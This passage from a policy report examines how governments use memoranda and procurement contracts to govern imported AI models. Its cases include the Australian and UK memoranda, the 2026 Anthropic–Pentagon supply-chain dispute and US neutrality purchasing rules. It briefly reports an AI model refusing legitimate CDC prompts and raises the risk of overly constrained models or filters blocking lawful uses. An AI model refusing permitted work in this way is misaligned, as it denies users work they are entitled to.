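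This is the clearest public example of a government testing an imported model and acting on the result. It happened because the government had engineers who could judge the answers and had not promised a launch date it couldn't move, not because of a contract clause. The government also had little to lose by waiting, since it was paying for use of the model and had not bought thousands of licences in advance. The published results cover accuracy and users' trust, and contain no sign that OpenAI had any special duty to report faults in the model.

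Britain signed a memorandum of understanding with the next developer, Anthropic, in February 2025, and the immediate goal was a chatbot to help citizens find public information and services, according to Forrester's *The UK Government Is Ready To Embrace AI*. Nearly a year later, the government chose Anthropic to build and pilot an assistant for GOV.UK, starting with help for jobseekers. A team with its own questions and marking scheme can use them to test either company's model.

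### What developers promise in memoranda

A project followed the Anthropic memorandum, but a memorandum alone gives the government very little it can enforce. Australia's memorandum is the easiest to examine because its text is public. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it on 1 April 2026.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) is about two pages long and covers research, startups, skills, energy and the economic effects of AI. The parties intend to hold technical exchanges on safety with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic will also "explore" working with the public service. Under its closing terms, the memorandum "is not intended to have legal effect" and commits neither side to future arrangements.

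| What a buyer would want | What the Australian memorandum contains |
|---|---|
| Tests before a model enters government | Technical exchanges to build a shared understanding of capabilities and risks |
| Notice of incidents | Nothing |
| Limits on the use of government data | Nothing |
| Notice of model changes | Nothing |
| A remedy if the company does not cooperate | Nothing |
| Fair competition with other suppliers | No preferential treatment in government procurement |

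The last row is worth copying because, without it, a rival bidder could reasonably suspect that the company on stage with the minister had an advantage in the next tender.

Public descriptions of the memorandum have been firmer than its text. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarised it as a list of things Anthropic "will" do, including working with the AI Safety Institute on safety. GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026) reported that Anthropic would share its findings on new models' risks and take part in joint safety evaluations. The memorandum does not mention evaluations. Anthropic may well carry them out, as it has similar arrangements with institutes in other countries, but Australia could not complain of a breach if Anthropic stopped.

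Officials understood this before the signing. The brief they prepared for ministers, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (2026) released in response to a freedom of information request, compared the memorandum to a "head agreement", under which departments might later negotiate detailed arrangements on AI safety or on the public service's use of AI. The government's first aim for the meeting was to encourage Anthropic to invest in Australia. A government trying to attract a company's data centres will find it awkward to press the company for incident reports at the same meeting, which is a good reason to leave those terms to a separate contract and a different negotiator.

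In the Medicare episode, the memorandum would not have required Anthropic to tell anyone if one of its models, instead of OpenAI's, had got into the statistics portal.

The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI Opportunities*, from July 2025, is voluntary and does not affect later purchasing decisions. It mentions a possible new programme for sharing technical information and an expanded partnership with the AI Security Institute. Seven months after the announcement, UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reported that the technology department had undertaken no trials under the memorandum. The department said this in response to a freedom of information request from Valliance, a consultancy.

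OpenAI's products reached government even without trials. When the Guardian pressed the department, it pointed to an October 2025 agreement for about 2,500 Ministry of Justice staff to use ChatGPT, according to Claw Times. OpenAI announced at the same time that business customers could store their data in Britain, which matters to a ministry that handles court and prison records. The company offered this to all its British business customers, so the ministry did not have to negotiate for it. The offer covers where data is stored, but not whether ChatGPT's answers are right or who reports faults.

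Rwanda signed a three-year memorandum with Anthropic in February 2026 that gives government developer teams access to the company's AI tools, with training and technical support. It also includes support for the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths, according to the Ministry of ICT and Innovation's *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*. Anthropic described it as its first memorandum with an African government to cover several sectors. It builds on a 2025 education partnership.

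For a country with few AI engineers, the training may be worth more than the software. In its account, the ministry stresses responsible use and local needs but does not mention acceptance tests, incident notices or rules on what Anthropic may do with the data. The memorandum or later agreements may include such terms. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law restricts storing personal data abroad, so health records would have some protection whatever the memorandum contains.

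The account gives no price either. If the tools are free, Rwanda may have no tender in which to set terms. The government could address this through its national AI policy, which, according to the Working Group, provides for procurement guidelines and training for purchasing officials. The best time to finish those guidelines is before the three years end and Anthropic or a competitor asks to be paid.

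### Guidance, signatures and use

A clause in a published template has no effect until a supplier signs it, and even a signed clause may never be used. There is less public evidence of signed clauses than of published templates, and less still of clauses being used.

| Term | Written in guidance | Signed | Shown in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with consequences | Australian template, as an option; EU clauses | Often inadequate in the American state contracts Cusenza read | GOV.UK Chat's delay after poor results, though no clause required it |
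| Incident notice | GSA clause; Australian template; EU clauses | Part of the 3.0% of provisions on cybersecurity in three American states | No public case of a supplier reporting a harmful answer to an importing government |
| Data terms | All the main templates | Common, because developers' business terms already include many of them | Danish schools' changed terms with Google, after a regulator's order |
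| Fairness checks | Chile's standard terms; EU clauses | About 90 provisions in 215 American contracts | No public case of a supplier failing one |
| Facts about the model | GovAI Coalition's FactSheet | Compulsory in cities that adopt the coalition's policy | 39 completed forms, of which 21 gave no performance results |
| Money back | Australian template | Deloitte's contract with the employment department | A$97,587 refund |

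The FactSheet figures from Kuehnert and colleagues are a reason for caution about the last column, because a requirement can be in use without producing what the buyer most needs.

Two of the most important texts are too new to judge. The GSA clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026. Australia's full template is a year older, but contracts that used it from the start are still recent, and the government does not appear to have published a count of them. India's tenders for AI models and staff show what a government asked for and what bidders objected to, so they provide evidence for the first two columns only.

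The gaps in the last column may mean that buyers are not using their rights, or that they are using them privately. Suppliers rarely announce service credits, and a contract manager who gets a fault repaired by telephone has no reason to publicise it. The Deloitte letters are public only because somebody requested them. The shortage of contract managers makes it more likely that buyers are not using their rights, but does not prove it.

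Valliance's request put one question to one department and got a clear answer. A journalist or an opposition politician could find out more with little effort by asking every ministry what an auditor would ask about tests, incident notices and recovered money. A finance ministry could also require each agency to include the answers in its annual return.

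## How far procurement can stand in for a statute

If every ministry reported its test results, incident notices and recovered money each year, and the figures were good, the government would know that its contracts protected its own staff and records. But it would not know whether they had helped a private clinic or a patient who uses a chatbot at home, and a statute would cover both.

### Speed and revision

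Contract rules can take effect faster than statutes. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from the Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024, and Brazil's bill is still pending. GSA took about seven and a half months from its first draft to the date its clause took effect. It saved time by issuing the clause as a class deviation, a change an agency makes to its own purchasing rules ahead of formal rulemaking. Will reported that officials could use the clause at once and add it to existing contracts.

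Contracts are also easier to correct than statutes. If the health ministry finds that a limit of 39 bad letters in 600 is too lax, it can tighten the limit at the next renewal, whereas a legislature that had written the number into an Act would have to amend the Act. This advantage shrinks as contracts get longer, and the American state AI contracts collected in 2023 ran for seven years on average.

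A government can also learn from its contracts before it legislates. Unlike a drafter who starts from another country's Act, officials who have spent two years reading incident notices and reports of failed tests should know which duties suppliers can meet.

A government can drop a contract rule as easily as its predecessor made it. GSA's clause lasts until the agency rescinds it or turns it into a formal regulation.

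### Effects beyond government purchasing

The most ambitious claim for procurement is that suppliers will change what they sell to everyone, because making one product is cheaper than making two. The best evidence comes from buildings. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied 735 Californian cities from 2001 to 2008. Some required new municipal buildings to meet an environmental standard, nearly always the non-profit US Green Building Council's LEED. The rules did not apply to private developers.

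The researchers matched 26 cities that had adopted such a rule with 180 that had not. The matched cities had similar populations and a similar share of Toyota Prius cars, a measure of green tastes. They also compared 80 cities that bordered an adopter with 291 similar cities. The outcomes were the number of private buildings that developers registered for LEED and the number of local professionals who passed the LEED exam.

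| Cities | Extra private registrations for each year of the policy | Extra accredited professionals for each year of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| With a rule for public buildings | 2.1 (30% increase) | 9.2 (22%) |
| Next to a city with a rule | 0.15 (12%) | 0.7 (10%) |

The neighbouring cities' own governments had no rule, so favourable treatment by local permit officials can't explain the increase there. The evidence for the adopting cities is weaker. When the same cities were followed from year to year, the increase was still statistically significant in the neighbouring cities but not in the adopting ones. Simcoe and Toffel also counted registrations, which are declarations of intent to build green. The evidence that LEED buildings cost less to run is mixed.

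If the rules had worked by making people aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in cities with greener tastes, and it was not. If they had worked by making green supplies cheaper, the effect should have been larger in small cities, where competition is weak, but if anything it was larger in big ones. The explanation that fits best is that the rules broke a deadlock. Developers wouldn't plan LEED buildings without architects who knew the standard, and architects wouldn't study it without clients, until public buildings gave them their first ones.

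The evidence on computers is thinner. In April 1993 President Clinton ordered federal agencies to buy computers that qualified for Energy Star, an energy-saving label that the US Environmental Protection Agency had launched the year before. Computers that switch themselves to a low-power mode soon became normal in shops as well as government offices. Simcoe and Toffel cite a 2003 study by Siemens, which suggested that the government's preference for the label had increased innovation in energy-efficient electronics. But large manufacturers had joined the scheme before the order, so it is hard to say how much of the change federal purchasing caused.

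Simcoe and Toffel themselves warn against applying their result where government buys a small share of the market, private buyers gain little, or standards are already mature. The comparison with imported models is not encouraging:

| Condition | Green buildings in California | Foundation models in an importing country |
|---|---|---|
| Government's share of the market | 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | 0.36% of one developer's 2025 revenue, for a government with 200,000 office staff |
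| Gain to private buyers | Rents 3–5% higher in certified buildings | Fewer errors, but few customers can measure them |
| Standard | One new standard that was pulling ahead | Several competing certificates, forms and clauses |
| Who has to change | Local architects and builders, after an exam that cost about $350 | A developer abroad |

The last row matters most, because the Californian effect worked through local people who could learn something new at low cost. In an importing country, these people are testers and resellers, not model developers. If 40 ministries each had three AI contracts and ran the full 1,800-case test on every one once a year, the marking would take 36,000 hours, or the work of about 21 full-time staff. That is enough to support a few local testing firms, which a private clinic could then hire. I expect this would help private users more than any change in the model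 itself.

Developers may also offer a setting to everyone once they have built it for one customer. Low-power mode spread partly because it cost so little to include, and a button that exports logs or turns off training on prompts is similarly cheap to add. Anything more expensive may stay with the customer that paid for it. Anthropic, for example, has made a separate version of Claude for American national security agencies since March 2025, and nothing obliges it to give other customers that version's terms.

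Simcoe and Toffel point out a risk in the other direction, that a sharp threshold can draw suppliers to just above it, including some who would otherwise have done better. A reseller that knows the limit is 39 bad letters has no reason to aim for ten, which is an argument for giving marks for accuracy above the minimum.

### Can a buyer be a regulator?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, who criticizes the EU model clauses, argues more generally that public buyers have neither the skill nor the independence to regulate AI, and that when they adopt industry's rules, the contract gives those rules the government's authority. He would prefer that an independent body control the public sector's use of AI.

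There is a good reply to the concern that public buyers lack the skill to regulate AI. A new regulator has to hire from the same small pool of specialists, and a central purchasing agency can use a few of them on behalf of every ministry. Statutes can depend on industry standards too. The EU's AI Act relies on European standards bodies to turn its general duties into technical requirements, and company employees sit on the committees that write them. Buyers also have thousands of their own letters and leaflets to test a product on, which many regulators lack.

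I find the point about independence harder to answer. The health ministry wants its chosen assistant to succeed. Giving a reviewer in the finance ministry a veto helps, but the reviewer and the health minister answer to the same cabinet. A statute can give a regulator its own budget and a head whom ministers can't easily dismiss, while a circular can do little of either.

### Who is bound, when, and who decided

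The best-known case against relying on contracts is procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman's *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), which calls regulation by contract "flexible yet profoundly inadequate". Contracts bind only their parties and lack the public deliberation, democratic accountability and durability of statutes. Enforcement also comes late, because a federal contractor in a dispute usually has to keep working and claim money afterwards. Some of the Pentagon's AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the normal procurement rules, so the parties negotiate even the dispute procedure.

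Her objection about timing concerns suppliers trying to hold a government to limits on its use of AI. The roles are reversed for an importing government, which enforces limits on a supplier and already has quick remedies in suspension and withheld payment.

But the objection applies in full when a contract is supposed to restrain the buyer. Suppose a police force agrees not to use an assistant to compile lists of protesters, then does so. The supplier is the only other party, and it may not know. If it does know, it can complain and risk losing the customer, or stay quiet. The protesters can't enforce the contract. A statute could forbid the practice, whoever the supplier was, and let the protesters sue.

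GSA took two rounds of public comments, which shows that contract rules can be made openly. A finance ministry could do the same, publish its signed contracts and put its AI circular before a parliamentary committee. But it could also skip these steps, and usually will if it is in a hurry. Where governments do consult, they will need to invite patients' groups directly, because suppliers have the most at stake and the most lawyers.

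People harmed by an AI system gain the least from procurement terms, even where the contract lets outsiders enforce it. Such a clause might let a patient harmed by a mistranslated leaflet claim up to a fixed sum directly from the reseller, which would insure against these claims and add the premium to its price. Without the clause, the patient may have to sue the ministry, which can then try to recover the money from the reseller. This works tolerably well for people who use public services. A government that pays private clinics through a health insurance scheme can also attach AI terms to those payments, but people who use AI privately still gain nothing.

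### The Anthropic and Pentagon dispute

In 2026 the largest buyer used its contracts to remove safeguards, whereas the arguments so far depend on buyers using contracts to add them.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the terms for defence work were looser than the commercial ones but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The defence department recorded no objection on security grounds. It gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

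That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. A memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 9 January 2026, as Tillipman describes it, gave the department 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. It also told officials to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

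Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to address sabotage by adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude on those terms. Using the Act would imply that Claude was too important to do without, which conflicts with labeling it too dangerous to use.

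Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade any company that did business with the military from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. GSA immediately suspended Claude on its platform for agencies, and the Treasury removed it within a week. Yet on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, the under secretary handling the talks emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

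Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March.

| | San Francisco district court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | Designation under a defence procurement law, the president's ban and the order to contractors | Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Early ruling | Blocked all three on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend the designation |
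| Main ruling | For Anthropic on most claims, 27 August | For the Pentagon, 2–1, 25 September |
| Position in late November | Injunction against the ban and the order | Anthropic waiting to hear whether the full court will rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. The one memo in the record justifying the designation was four pages long and warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. But the evidence showed that the company could not access a model once it was running on the department's systems, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might be tampered with. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked, but not that it could impose a government-wide ban and a boycott as a penalty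 for speech.

The majority in Washington gave the Pentagon's judgement much more weight. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the designation was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal and rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the possibility of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

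Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, contending that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses. An army can't easily stop mid-operation to discuss terms of service. That is a reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to one, but it doesn't explain why a company with no military work should have had to stop dealing with Anthropic.

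Critics of the September ruling mostly worry about its reach. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors unsure where they stand. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the court relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

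On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, while Lin's injunction stops the agencies she ruled against from carrying out the wider ban.

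### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had reached its own deal with the Pentagon. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later admitted the deal was "rushed". OpenAI has published only parts of it. In those parts, OpenAI accepts "any lawful use" and refers to existing law and Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence.

In Tillipman's reading, the two companies' guardrails were similar in scope but left different people to interpret them. Anthropic wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. OpenAI's terms refer to laws that the government interprets, so the limits change if the government's interpretation does.

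After a public backlash, Altman announced amendments on 2 March. One bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of "U.S. persons and nationals". Tillipman worries that, because of the word "intentionally", the Pentagon could say that it collected information on Americans as a by-product of some other task. Neither this clause nor Anthropic's rule on surveillance protects foreigners, such as Kenyans or Brazilians.

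OpenAI argues that its real protection is technical. The Pentagon gets the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI controls the filters and keeps staff with security clearances involved. These controls could stop a forbidden use as it happens, which a lawsuit can't. But the published terms don't specify what happens if a filter blocks a lawful use, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect the use to be allowed.

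### A buyer that wants fewer safeguards

Hegseth used the methods this report recommends to ministries. He issued a binding instruction to officials, set a deadline, required standard wording in every contract and threatened to exclude a supplier that refused. He needed no new statute. A government that relies on contracts to make AI safer should expect a successor, or its own interior ministry, to know how to use them for the opposite purpose.

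Buyers sometimes have good reasons to want a safeguard removed. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. A health ministry with legitimate reasons to ask about dangerous pathogens could meet the same refusals and would be less able to get the developer's help. A buyer can reasonably negotiate exceptions for named tasks. A term allowing "any lawful use" names no tasks, so it permits everything the legislature has not yet forbidden, which may be a great deal in a country without an AI statute.

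An importing government can limit its own agencies by circular, for instance by banning the use of AI assistants to identify people at demonstrations. A later cabinet can withdraw the circular, however. Constitutions and privacy laws continue to apply whatever a contract allows, but a government that wants a limit on its own power to outlast the next election needs a statute.

### When the supplier's own government intervenes

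For governments that import AI, the more immediate lesson is that a dispute in the supplier's country can threaten their access. Hegseth's order to contractors, taken literally, covered the big American cloud companies, which work for the US military and also sell Claude to customers abroad. A ministry that used Claude through one of them could have lost access because of a dispute about American weapons. The district court blocked the order after 27 days.

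Government lawyers meanwhile told the court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unconnected with the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. A foreign ministry reading the original post on 27 February could not have known about this narrower interpretation.

More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about the company, and one of its partners moved a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration to a competing model. The threat to use the Defense Production Act raises a different danger, because that law also lets the president put government orders ahead of everyone else's.

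The health ministry can't prevent any of this, but it can prepare for it in the contract:

- The reseller should tell the ministry within two working days if a government restricts the developer's sales, or formally threatens to.
- The ministry should be able to leave without a fee if that happens.
- The reseller should help with the move for up to six months, the time that the US government allowed its own departments.

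Only the right to leave is certain to survive a real ban, since a cloud company that is barred from selling Claude can't promise to supply it for six more months. The ministry would then depend on the second-choice model it had already tested. Another American model would have been enough in the Anthropic case, but under a general US export restriction the ministry would need a model from another country or an open-weight model on its own computers.

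The dispute may also affect which promises developers will make. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic argues that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the ruling stands, a developer might hesitate to give a foreign ministry a written limit on a use it has to allow at home. That is a guess, and OpenAI's agreement shows that companies can still get some limits.

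### Ideological neutrality as a contract term

The US government has also used purchasing rules to influence what models say. In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes the order's two principles for language models that agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be nonpartisan, and its developer must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

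Most buyers would accept the truth-seeking principle, and the health ministry's test of guideline summaries is a version of it. The neutrality principle is harder to defend as neutral, because the order cites diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma and gives no example from the other side of American politics.

GSA put these "Unbiased AI Principles" into its March draft and later softened them to require "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity. The softer wording protects suppliers less than it seems to, because the government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time.

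The Pentagon then took the opposite approach. On 20 October, the day after GSA's clause took effect, its contracting chief, John Tenaglia, sent the armed services a memo stating that compliance with the president's principles was mandatory. He attached a form for choosing how much evidence to demand, along with wording for tenders and contracts, all of which officials can adapt to the risk of the purchase. According to one attachment, contractors further from the developer will have less information to give.

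It is too early to tell whether these rules have changed any model. If they do, foreign buyers may get the changed model too. The US government is the only one that might buy enough to affect a developer's main product, so an importing country is more likely to be affected by American purchasing rules than to change models through its own.

Other governments have been tempted to do the same. In March 2024 India's electronics ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering untested AI models, days after Google's Gemini had given an answer about the prime minister that a minister found unacceptable. The ministry dropped the requirement within two weeks. A tender would have been a quieter way to apply the same pressure, since a bidder that wants the contract is likely to agree without publicising the demand.

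No drafting rule can completely separate quality from politics. One government will see the health ministry's check for curter letters to poor districts as basic fairness, and the next may see it as ideology. Some precautions make abuse easier to see. The ministry can limit its tests to questions with a documented right answer or a stated comparison, publish the criteria, and have people outside the ministry mark a sample. It should also put any suspension in writing, with the failed cases attached. If a minister switches off an assistant for accurately summarising a critical audit report, an auditor, journalist or court can then ask for the file.
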